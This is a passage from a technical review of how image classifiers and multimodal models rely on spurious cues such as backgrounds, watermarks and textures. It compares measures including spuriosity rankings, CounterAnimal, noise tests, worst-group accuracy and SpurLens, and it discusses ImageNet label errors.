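Some of the negative gaps are probably due to chance. If every class had a true gap of 20 points and the estimates had a standard error of 18, about 13% of the estimates would be negative. The real error is likely to be smaller, because averaging over 89 models smooths out some of the differences on each image. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap as extreme as the one for "car wheel".

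It may also be unfair to count "sports car" as a mistake, since the photograph does show a sports car. To check how often this happens, Wang and colleagues used the Reassessed Labels (ReaL), which allow several labels per validation image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced ReaL and found that it removes more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

For the five classes with the most negative gaps, Wang and colleagues looked at the top and bottom 10% of validation images by spuriosity. Objects from several classes appeared in 80% of the high-spuriosity images and 8% of the low-spuriosity ones. The difference is large, though with 50 validation images per class, each group has only 25 images, so the percentages represent about 20 images and 2 images. Across all classes with gaps below −20 points, 42% of high-spuriosity images contained objects from several classes, compared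 with 14% of the whole validation set.

Wang and colleagues describe these images as label noise, though many of the labels are probably incomplete rather than false, since a photograph of a whole car does contain a car wheel. They suggest automatically cropping such images to the region that activates the core features, which for "car wheel" should leave mainly the wheel. But the crop depends on the core heatmaps, which crowd workers had checked only for the 20% of images that activate each feature most.

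### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

Audits have produced different estimates of how many validation images show objects from more than one class. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.9% for ReaL. It also lists three other audits from 2020 and 2021, which found 18.3% (Shankar and colleagues), 21.6% (Tsipras and colleagues) and 11.0% (Northcutt and colleagues). Some of these audits covered only selected images, and they used different rules for what to label.

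Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to an ImageNet class. They found objects from several classes in 33.3% of the images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Roughly 4,150 of the mislabelled images showed an object from another ImageNet class, and 1,886 (3.8% of the whole set) showed no object from any ImageNet class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports an earlier version of the project, which covered 625 classes and found no correct ImageNet label for about 5% of the images.

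These figures depend on the annotators too. They weren't experts on animal species, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checks was still under way when the paper appeared. The annotators had stopped labelling objects that were only a few dozen pixels wide, because the results depended on how hard each person looked.

Label errors are more common among the images that models get wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier review in which nearly half of the best models' remaining ImageNet errors turned out to be valid alternative answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models fail on. Of the 5,464 images the researchers could match to new annotations, 32% had no correct label.

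This could bias the spurious gap in either direction. If high-spuriosity images are mislabelled more often, as with the car wheels, models will seem less accurate on them and the gap will shrink. But if a photograph labelled "otter" actually shows a weasel in a field, it will rank near the bottom for spuriosity because it contains no water, and a model that correctly answers "weasel" will widen the otter gap. Recalculating the gaps on images whose original label is correct and complete would help separate these effects. About 57% of the validation set qualifies under the new annotations, which are public.

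The new boxes also allow a more recent test of removing an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each image to its largest annotated object, the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong vision transformer, fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Gemma 4, a multimodal language model from 2026, fell from 75.4% to 69.8%. Losing the context probably explains only part of the drop. The scoring is also stricter for crops, because the model can name any object in a full image but must name one particular object in a crop. Such tight crops also differ from the whole photographs that networks are trained on.

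### Retraining on images without the cue

The spuriosity ranking can also be used to select images for retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layers of five models, including ResNets and vision transformers, on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. This took minutes, because each image had to pass through the rest of the network only once. The spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while accuracy on the whole validation set fell by 1 to 3%.

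They compared retraining on 100 low-spuriosity images per class with retraining on the same number of random images or images that the model had misclassified. Random images did not close the gap. Misclassified images reduced it somewhat, but much less than low-spuriosity images did, and they lowered accuracy more. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the misclassified images had bad labels, which the results on ImageNet-Hard make plausible.

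The researchers stopped retraining as soon as the gap fell below 5 points, so the small final gap is partly a result of the procedure. The comparison with the other two methods and the small loss of overall accuracy are more informative. Accuracy also became much more even across the whole spuriosity ranking, not just at its two ends. However, the researchers used the same neural features to choose the training images and to measure the improvement, so a test with independently labelled cues would be more convincing.

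A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls on images *with* the cue. Suppose retraining changes a model's accuracy from 90% to 85% on otters in water and from 70% to 82% on otters on land. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3. On a balanced set, accuracy rises from 80% to 83.5%, but on a collection in which 95% of the otters are in water, it falls from 89% to about 85%. Whether the retraining is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model and how serious each kind of error is.

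Retraining on low-spuriosity images may not suit classes with negative gaps. For example, models already do well on close-ups of car wheels, so more training on close-ups doesn't address the photographs they get wrong. The average gap could also be near zero even when some classes have large positive gaps and others have large negative ones.

### CounterAnimal

Researchers can label the usual cue by hand instead of using neural features to find images that lack it. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with wildlife photographs. The team, which is not the one behind the spuriosity rankings, wanted a test for CLIP because most existing tests targeted shortcuts that models learn from ImageNet.

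The CounterAnimal dataset has 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" animal photographs from 45 classes, grouped by background. Its creators collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. They removed unclear pictures by hand and sorted the rest by background, such as snow, grass, water or sky. Then they ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million captioned images from the LAION collection, and kept the classes in which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. In each class, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the hard group.

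That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. Each class has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs, so at 80% accuracy the standard error of one class's gap is about 5 points, much smaller than the 18-point spurious gap.

These are some of the results over all 45 classes, with each model choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names:

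| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered for quality) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 |
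| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Unlike the 89-model study, this one varied the data and the model separately. For a ViT-B/16, increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion LAION images hardly changed the drop, but using filtered data reduced it by 5 or 6 points. With the data fixed at LAION-2B, replacing ViT-B/16 with the much larger ViT-bigG/14 reduced the drop by 9 points. Among models trained on ImageNet, the drop ranged from 8 to 20 points. So the choice of model matters a good deal even when the data stays the same, though these models differ more in size and design than in training method.

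Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the training method more directly, using artificial pictures from nine classes, each of which usually appeared with its own background colour. They trained some CLIP models further by matching the pictures with captions, and others by ordinary training on class labels. When they changed the colours, the models trained with captions did no better than the others. This supports the view that data matters more than method, at least for this simple cue and these two methods.

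They also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to the cues in CounterAnimal. This comparison is hard to interpret because the hard groups were chosen because a CLIP model did worst on them. As expected, that model has the largest drop, and other CLIP models may share its weaknesses. In contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than the linear classifiers it was compared with. Its cues included 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had found by searching an ImageNet classifier. Both studies found that larger CLIP models did better.

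Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models that could choose from only 20 names per photograph. Accuracy fell less, by 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA-1.5, but these models recognised fewer than half of even the easy animals, so they had less accuracy to lose. Both models are now old, and researchers have since ranked the failures of newer multimodal models in similar ways.

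In another natural test, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. This is an extreme case, because the researchers had searched for the cues with the largest differences in accuracy.

The backgrounds in CounterAnimal may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the animal's pose and visibility can also differ. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched and may be partly hidden by branches. But the background probably causes some of the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu et al., 2025) used a program to isolate the objects in each picture before classifying them, which improved accuracy on CounterAnimal and four other datasets. One version of the method uses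 the correct label to decide which object to keep, so it can't serve as a practical classifier.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a more controlled test, which places 33 classes, from bullfrogs to dishwashers, on the same set of generated backgrounds. This prevents one class from having easier backgrounds than another, but loses the advantage of using unedited photographs.

CounterAnimal has label errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 293 of its photographs are mislabelled, based on cases where the models GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree on an answer that contradicts the label. They assume that an answer shared by the two models is as reliable on CounterAnimal as on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful, because the hard photographs have backgrounds that misled a CLIP model, and SigLIP2-g, like CLIP, was trained to match images with text. If a background misleads both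 GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, they can agree on a wrong answer, and the estimate will count a correct label as an error.

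## Do the different measures agree about which models rely on shortcuts?

The measures agree only in part. Adversarially trained networks do badly on noise tests, on photographs without the usual cue, and on photographs that show only the cue. But the same tests give conflicting results for CLIP and for vision transformers. One reason is that the tests measure different properties, and a classifier can have one without the others.

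Noise tests measure whether a classifier's answer changes when researchers disturb the cue but not the object. The spurious gap and CounterAnimal measure how much worse a classifier recognises the object when the cue is missing. Spurious ImageNet measures whether a classifier predicts the object's label when the image contains the cue but not the object.

### Four ways to use water

Imagine four classifiers that detect animals and water perfectly but use different rules for answering "otter". The table shows which pictures each one gets right:

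| Rule for answering "otter" | Otter in water | Same picture, water hidden | Otter on land | Empty lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal is there | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Water is there | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both are there | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Either is there | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The "either" classifier loses no accuracy when the water is removed, so its spurious gap is zero, but it labels every empty lake "otter". The "both" classifier never labels an empty lake "otter", but it misses every otter on land. A test of whether a classifier needs water would therefore miss the "either" classifier's shortcut, and a test of whether water alone is sufficient for the label "otter" would miss the "both" classifier's.

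Relative core sensitivity (RCS), the score from the noise tests, can't distinguish the "both" classifier from the "either" classifier. Suppose noise completely hides whatever it covers. The "animal" classifier is then right 100% of the time with noise on the water and 0% with noise on the animal, which gives an RCS of 1. The "water" classifier gets −1. The "both" classifier is always wrong and the "either" classifier is always right, whichever region has the noise. RCS divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest possible gap, and in each case both gaps are zero, so the score is 0/0. If each classifier occasionally departed from its rule, equally often whichever region had the noise, the two would score 0 despite making opposite mistakes.

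In this table, hiding the water always has the same effect as removing it, so sensitivity and need look identical. They can differ in real networks because the noise leaves the water partly recognisable. RCS can also be low for a network that loses little accuracy wherever the noise is placed. The transformer ConViT-B/16 has an RCS of 0.18, but it lost only 1.00 point of accuracy with noise around the object and 3.76 with noise on it.

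Neuhaus and colleagues similarly object that the earlier work with noise and heatmaps leaves it unclear whether the cues identified there are harmful.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which cues a network uses in natural photographs, so there is no correct answer to check a measure against. Researchers can get around this by adding a cue to the training pictures. Bacha and George (2025) did this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, using three classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. They put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures and left the ships and cars unchanged. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for each of 17 shares of dog pictures with a square, ranging from 0% to 100%.

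They then tested each network on dogs without the square and on ships with it. The first test measures whether the network needs the square, and the second measures whether the square can override a visible object of another class. Accuracy fell on both tests as the share of training dogs with the square rose. The networks soon began to label marked ships "dog", but could still recognise unmarked dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the square.

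Over much of the range, these networks therefore behaved rather like the "either" classifier. The training data may explain why. If 85 of every 100 dogs have a square, the network still has to learn what a dog looks like to get the other 15 right. But no ship or car in the training data has a square, so the rule "a square means dog" never causes an error in training. A researcher who tested only unmarked dogs could have concluded that the square hardly mattered.

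In a second experiment, Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square on the training pictures of sheep but not on any test pictures. The network often labelled the unmarked test sheep "cow", so here it did need the square. The training set apparently had few or no unmarked sheep, whereas most of the CIFAR-10 runs included unmarked training pictures of the marked class.

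The sheep example also shows a weakness of heatmaps. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to an image of a sheep that the network had called a cow, the heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the red square, because the square wasn't in the image. A heatmap of one test image can only show the influence of cues that are present, so it can't show that the network failed because a cue was missing.

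Bacha and George therefore made heatmaps of the training pictures instead. Their method first works out how the network's weights would change if it trained a little more on one training picture, and how they would change if it trained on the test picture. It then compares the two directions:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}})\big),$$

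where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error on a picture and $\theta$ its weights. A score near 1 means that training on one picture would also reduce the error on the other, and a negative score means that it would increase it. The second step measures how much $S$ would change if each pixel of the training picture changed slightly. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

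To check whether these maps find pixels that matter, they kept the highest-scoring 20% of a training picture's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network for one more step. The error on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%.

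On the CIFAR-10 networks, the maps concentrated more on the square as more dog pictures had one. This result comes from only five marked ships for each share of marked dogs, with ten training pictures per ship. The square is also much easier to locate than water, because it always looks the same and sits in the same corner, while water varies from picture to picture and touches the otter. Still, a measure that misses a planted square is unlikely to be reliable for water. Running noise tests and spuriosity rankings on these networks would show at what point each one detects the shortcut, but Bacha and George tested only their own method and Grad-CAM.

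### What each test says about the same kinds of model

For ImageNet models there is no such answer key, but several groups of models have been through more than one test. The noise results below come from the 42 models of Singla and colleagues, the missing-cue results from the 89 models of Wang and colleagues, and the cue-alone results from Spurious ImageNet, where a higher AUC is better:

| Models | Noise | Cue missing | Cue alone |
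|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNets | Average RCS 0.38, against 0.44 for ordinary ResNets | Furthest below expectation | Lowest mean AUCs, 0.630 and 0.651 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | Its two transformers have the lowest RCS, 0.14 and 0.12 | Furthest above expectation | Not tested |
| Vision transformers | Average RCS 0.23, against 0.41 for convolutional networks | No strong difference | No clear difference |
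| Models with larger pretraining sets | No separate comparison | No separate comparison | ImageNet-21k usually helps, other large collections less consistently |

The agreement on adversarial training is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three tests depend on robust ResNet-50s. One supplied the masks for the noise test and the spuriosity scores for the missing-cue test, and another supplied the cues in Spurious ImageNet. If robust ResNets tend to rely on similar cues, a test built from those cues will detect shortcut reliance more often in them than in other networks. Robust ResNets are also much less accurate: the two in the cue-alone test score about 57% on ImageNet, and poor recognition of the real object also lowers the AUC.

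Two results suggest that the finding is still real. The robust network with an AUC of 0.651 comes from the crowd study and wasn't used to choose the cues or photographs for Spurious ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues, who used hand-drawn outlines instead of a network's heatmaps, also found that adversarially trained ResNets depended unusually heavily on the background. Adversarial training, at least in the strong form that most of these networks received, therefore doesn't seem to protect against shortcuts and probably increases reliance on them.

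### Why does CLIP come out both worst and best?

Two zero-shot CLIP transformers have the lowest RCS in the noise test. But in the missing-cue test, zero-shot CLIP has the highest average "effective robustness" of any type of model, and robust ResNets have the lowest. A plot of this score for all 89 models in the appendix of *Spuriosity Rankings* confirms that the paper's introduction swaps the two groups.

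Part of the explanation is that the two tests make different comparisons. Effective robustness is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{bot}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{top}}),$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{top}}$ and $\text{acc}_{\text{bot}}$ are a model's accuracies on the images with the highest and lowest spuriosity, and $\beta$ is the straight line that best predicts the second from the first over all 89 models. A positive value means that the model lost less accuracy than its performance on the high-spuriosity images would predict. It doesn't mean that the model lost less than other models did.

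Suppose model A scores 80% on the high group and 64% on the low group, where the line predicts 60%. Model B scores 95% and 83%, where the line predicts 85%. A has an effective robustness of +4 points and B of −2, but A's accuracy fell by 16 points and B's by 12. For a user who wants to know how many otters on land a model will miss, the relevant figures are the low-group accuracies, 64% and 83%. Effective robustness is more useful for comparing training methods, because it accounts for how accurate models tend to do better on both groups.

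The noise test uses a different adjustment. With noise outside the core region, the CLIP version of ViT-B/32 lost 7.67 points of accuracy, almost the same as ResNet-50's 7.75. As a share of accuracy without noise, CLIP's loss was somewhat larger, at 10.5% against 8.4%. Their RCS scores differ widely (0.12 for CLIP and 0.46 for ResNet-50) mainly because noise on the object lowered CLIP's accuracy by 17.25 points and ResNet-50's by 34.64. CLIP's low RCS therefore mostly reflects its robustness to noise on the object, which isn't obviously a fault.

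So the two results are compatible. Zero-shot CLIP seems to handle missing cues relatively well given its accuracy, and noise on the object hurts it only slightly more than noise elsewhere. Neither result shows whether a cue alone can make CLIP give the wrong label.

Spurious ImageNet can't be used to compare zero-shot CLIP with other models, because the CLIP models tested on it had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. One of them, a ViT-L/14, has a mean AUC of 0.912, among the better scores. But Wang and colleagues found that much of CLIP's advantage disappeared once they trained a new final layer for it on ImageNet, so a fine-tuned CLIP model's score is a poor guide to how the zero-shot version would perform. CounterAnimal did test zero-shot models, but on backgrounds chosen because a CLIP model struggled with them.

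### Are transformers more prone to shortcuts?

Only the noise test suggests that transformers rely more on spurious features than ResNets do, and that result depends on how the transformers were trained. Singla and colleagues tested several models trained without labels by two methods, DINO and MoCo-v3, with a final layer fitted afterwards. With DINO, two transformers had RCS scores of 0.33 and 0.34, and a ResNet-50 scored 0.34. With MoCo-v3, the transformers scored 0.34 and 0.29, and the ResNet-50 scored 0.28. Training without labels raised the average RCS of transformers by 0.10 and lowered that of ResNets by 0.15, which closed the gap between them. The gap remained among CLIP models, where ResNets averaged 0.25 and transformers 0.13.

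The size of the patches into which a transformer cuts the picture also mattered. In the original ViT design, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the average RCS from 0.29 to 0.19, a drop more than half as large as the difference between the averages for convolutional networks and transformers.

Singla and colleagues suspect that training methods explain some of this. Most of the transformers they tested were trained on heavily altered images, and some alterations may damage the object. If the object is often damaged during training, a network might learn to use the surroundings instead. They present this as a conjecture that needs detailed experiments.

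*Spuriosity Rankings* gives another reason to doubt the comparison. Its appendix criticises noise tests of the kind Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, although three of the paper's four authors wrote the 42-model noise study. Wang and colleagues object that these tests use unnatural pictures and depend on noise strength. They also object that some newer models, especially transformers, have seen noisy pictures in training, so a drop in accuracy doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

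RCS adjusts for general noise tolerance, which partly answers the last objection. But the adjustment is valid only if a model tolerates noise equally well everywhere in the picture. A transformer that learned to cope with noisy objects but not noisy backgrounds would get a low score without relying on backgrounds in ordinary photographs. Tests with real photographs show no clear difference between the two designs, so the claim that transformers rely more on spurious features is not well supported.

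### Does a larger training set help?

Only the cue-alone test has compared enough models with different pretraining data to show much about how that data affects reliance on shortcuts. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generally did better on it, but more photographs didn't always help. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 also trained on YFCC-100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos, scored 0.804, compared with 0.851 for one trained only on ImageNet. The model with the extra data was also 2 points less accurate on ImageNet, so that data may not fully explain its lower score.

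CounterAnimal's results for CLIP suggest something similar about need, since filtering the training data helped more than enlarging it. No noise test has varied the training data in this way.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

Separate research uses small benchmarks in which every image is labelled for one cue chosen in advance. In Waterbirds the cue is the background, because its creators pasted most of the birds onto matching backgrounds. In CelebA's hair-colour task the cue is gender, because few men in the collection are blond.

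The usual score is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test images into groups by class and cue, calculate the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark along with a training method that directly improves the worst group. Suppose a network gets these results on 1,000 birds:

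| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 456 of 475 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Land birds | 20 of 25 (80%) | 456 of 475 (96%) |

The classifier is right for 947 of the 1,000 birds, so its overall accuracy is 94.7%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, but this figure is less precise because it is based on only 25 birds, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. Benchmarks can make it more precise by including a larger share of birds on the unusual background in the test set than in the training set.

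Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish between a network that needs the usual background to recognize a class and one for which the background alone is sufficient. A water bird on land lacks its usual background and has that of the other class. If the network calls it a land bird, the missing water and the visible land may both be responsible. The "either" classifier from the first table would call every land bird on water a water bird, and the "both" classifier would call every water bird on land a land bird, so each would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Worst-group accuracy has an advantage over RCS here because it reveals the reliance on background in both classifiers, but we have to check which group did badly to tell them apart.

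The score also doesn't measure reliance on cues that nobody labelled. A network could do equally well for men and women in CelebA and still rely on the skin-colour cue that Wang and colleagues noticed. These benchmarks have only two classes and one labelled cue, so they would also miss many of the collisions found in ImageNet, where one class's cue is a core feature of another.

Methods that do well on small benchmarks such as Waterbirds may not do well elsewhere. Several of them find the images that a first network gets wrong and give those images more weight in further training. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version of this on ImageNet, retraining on misclassified images, and it worked poorly. They suggest that the biases in the small benchmarks are too simple. Errors in Waterbirds usually come from the network relying on the background, while errors in ImageNet may just as well come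 from wrong labels.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the small benchmarks also disagree with each other. The best training methods on one can perform poorly on another. They set out three conditions a benchmark should meet before anyone uses it to judge methods, and concluded that certain benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well a method works and that several methods are not robust enough for widespread use.

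They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the user's own problem, instead of looking for an overall winner. This is sensible if the benchmarks pose different problems. The advice is easiest to follow when the user already suspects a particular cue, such as a hospital's markings on an X-ray. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and hundreds of cues, no single small benchmark is likely to be similar enough.

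### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

A benchmark that labels only one cue can also make a method for reducing shortcut reliance look better than it is. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested training methods on artificial pictures of cars that had two cues, the background and an object beside the car. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other.

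Suppose, for example, that a network needs a total logit of 4 to be confident that a car belongs in the city. It gets 2 from the buildings in the background, 1 from a fire hydrant beside the car and 1 from the car itself. A new training method removes the contribution of the buildings, so the network has to make up the missing 2. If it draws equally on the hydrant and the car, each now contributes 2. Someone who tested the network by varying only the background would conclude that the shortcut was gone, even though the network now relies more on the hydrant as well as on the car.

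The same paper found a shortcut in ImageNet that earlier searches had missed. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, and a wide range of networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to photographs of other objects pushed the networks' predictions towards "carton".

A watermark is a good test of the discovery methods in earlier sections because it is clearly not part of the object. It is also thin, semi-transparent and spread across the picture, so it is hard to see in a coarse heatmap. Anyone who knows about the watermark can easily add it to any photograph and measure its effect directly. The coloured square on the CIFAR-10 ships allows a similar test, though nobody planted the watermark shortcut on purpose.

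### Texture or shape?

The longest-running disagreement of this kind is about core features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, while ordinary ImageNet networks mostly named the texture. The result became a standard example of how networks and people recognize objects differently.

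Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that pictures with conflicting cues force a choice between them, so they instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts of an object. The results also varied by field, with networks for ordinary photographs depending most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

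Both results can be true of the same network. Suppose its logit for an animal goes up by 5 when it detects the animal's texture and by 4 when it detects its shape, and any logit above 3 is enough for a correct answer on an ordinary photograph. Given a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, the network gives "elephant" 5 and "cat" 4. It answers "elephant" every time, so it is completely biased towards texture by the conflict test. If researchers remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the logit for "cat" is still 4 and the answer is still correct, so the network doesn't need texture at all by the suppression test.

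The conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, so Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues' result is a better guide to pictures in which an object has an unusual surface. The suppression test shows which cues the network can do without, so Burgert and colleagues' result is a better guide to blurred or low-quality pictures that have lost their texture. Cues are hard to suppress separately, though. Blurring a photograph enough to remove fur also removes whiskers, which are partly a shape cue.

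The cues a network relies on also differ from class to class. When Wang and colleagues altered the regions that activate each labelled feature, removing colour from the body of the European green lizard was particularly harmful. In a picture of a bookcase, where the books count as a spurious feature, rotating small patches of the books broke up their shapes and led the network to predict "tobacco shop". In a picture of a desktop computer, blurring the keyboard and desk corrected a wrong prediction, so their texture had been misleading the network. Any test that averages over 1,000 classes hides differences like these.

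## Can language models and object detectors replace human annotators?

Measuring a shortcut requires proposing a cue, judging whether it is part of the object, and finding the photographs that contain it. Singla and Feizi used a robust network to propose cues and find the photographs, and crowd workers to judge the cues. Their pipeline could only propose patterns for which the network had a neural feature, and it found no spurious feature in almost two-thirds of ImageNet's classes.

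Parsa Hosseini, Sumit Nawathe and colleagues designed *SpurLens* (2025, revised 2026) to automate all three jobs. The team includes Moayeri and Feizi, who also worked on the human-labelled rankings. A language model generates and evaluates cues in words, and an object detector finds them in photographs. The researchers then use the sorted photographs to test multimodal models, which answer questions about images.

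### From a list of words to two gaps

For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 things that commonly appear with it, such as a road or a storm drain for "fire hydrant". A program removes duplicates and any cue whose name shares a word with the object's. GPT-4 then answers questions about each remaining cue. A cue is kept only if GPT-4 says that it can exist without the object, that it isn't part of the object, and that neither nearly always appears with the other. Further questions remove cues that would confuse the detector, such as sunlight, which has no clear outline, or anything that looks like the object.

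The detector, OWLv2, can search for anything a user names in words. It draws boxes around what it finds and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. A photograph's score for a cue is the highest confidence of any box labeled with that cue, or 0 if there is no such box. If OWLv2 finds two storm drains in a photograph, with confidences of 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.7.

The researchers sort the photographs separately for each cue and take the top $K$ and the bottom $K$. They show each of these to a multimodal model with three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", which it must answer with yes or no. Averaging the answers gives two gaps:

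$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{false-report gap} = P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{no object, no cue})$$

The recognition gap adapts the spurious gap to yes-or-no questions and measures how much a model relies on the cue to recognise an object. The false-report gap measures how much more often the model reports an absent object when the cue is present. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of zero on both measures, so the underlying rates matter too.

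For each model and object, the researchers keep only the cue with the largest gap, then average these gaps over all objects in a collection.

### What the tested models got wrong

The tests used three collections. COCO contains everyday scenes in which people have outlined objects from 80 categories. The researchers left out "person" because it was too broad. From ImageNet, they took the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, and they also used the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" with the cue and then without it:

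| Model | COCO, object present | ImageNet, object present | COCO, object absent | ImageNet, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% → 80.1% | 98.4% → 91.7% | 13.5% → 1.8% | 12.1% → 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 96.9% → 86.4% | 97.0% → 83.3% | 6.8% → 0.3% | 18.8% → 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% → 80.0% | 90.6% → 72.9% | 18.1% → 3.8% | 9.0% → 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% → 79.6% | 93.0% → 77.3% | 21.8% → 2.7% | 18.4% → 1.0% |
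| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% → 67.6% | 95.7% → 83.8% | 11.2% → 1.4% | 5.2% → 0.2% |

The most quoted result is that GPT-4o-mini reports absent objects 26 times as often on ImageNet when the cue is present. On COCO, the ratio is eight. The ImageNet ratio is imprecise because the rate without the cue is rounded to 0.2%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 35. Rounding has less effect on the difference between the two rates, which is 5 percentage points. The paper also states that every model's rate rose at least 18-fold on ImageNet, but its own table shows a tenfold rise for Qwen-3.5-9B, a model from February 2026.

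On Hard ImageNet, the average recognition gap ranged from 5.9 points for Qwen2-VL to 15.0 for Llama 3.2, but gaps varied widely between objects. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 67.2 points between keyboards with and without a wrist rest, and 3.0 between zebras with and without dirt.

When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of those with the cue and 1.4% of those without, so forcing a yes or no doesn't explain the false reports. They also tried two older benchmarks, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, so the well-known hair-colour shortcut had almost no effect on blond people. The background shortcut in Waterbirds remained. LLaVA recognised 59.3% of water birds on water and 13.2% on land, although the birds are pasted onto their backgrounds, which may confuse a model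 for other reasons.

The researchers warn against using their results to rank models, because the method looks for a strong cue for each model and may miss the strongest. The cues also differ between models. For bicycles, the cue was a basket for four of the models and a water bottle for GPT-4o-mini. So Qwen-3.5-9B's smaller gap on COCO isn't evidence that it is more reliable than GPT-4o-mini. Qwen-3.5-9B also has twice the recognition gap of the older Qwen2-VL on ImageNet.

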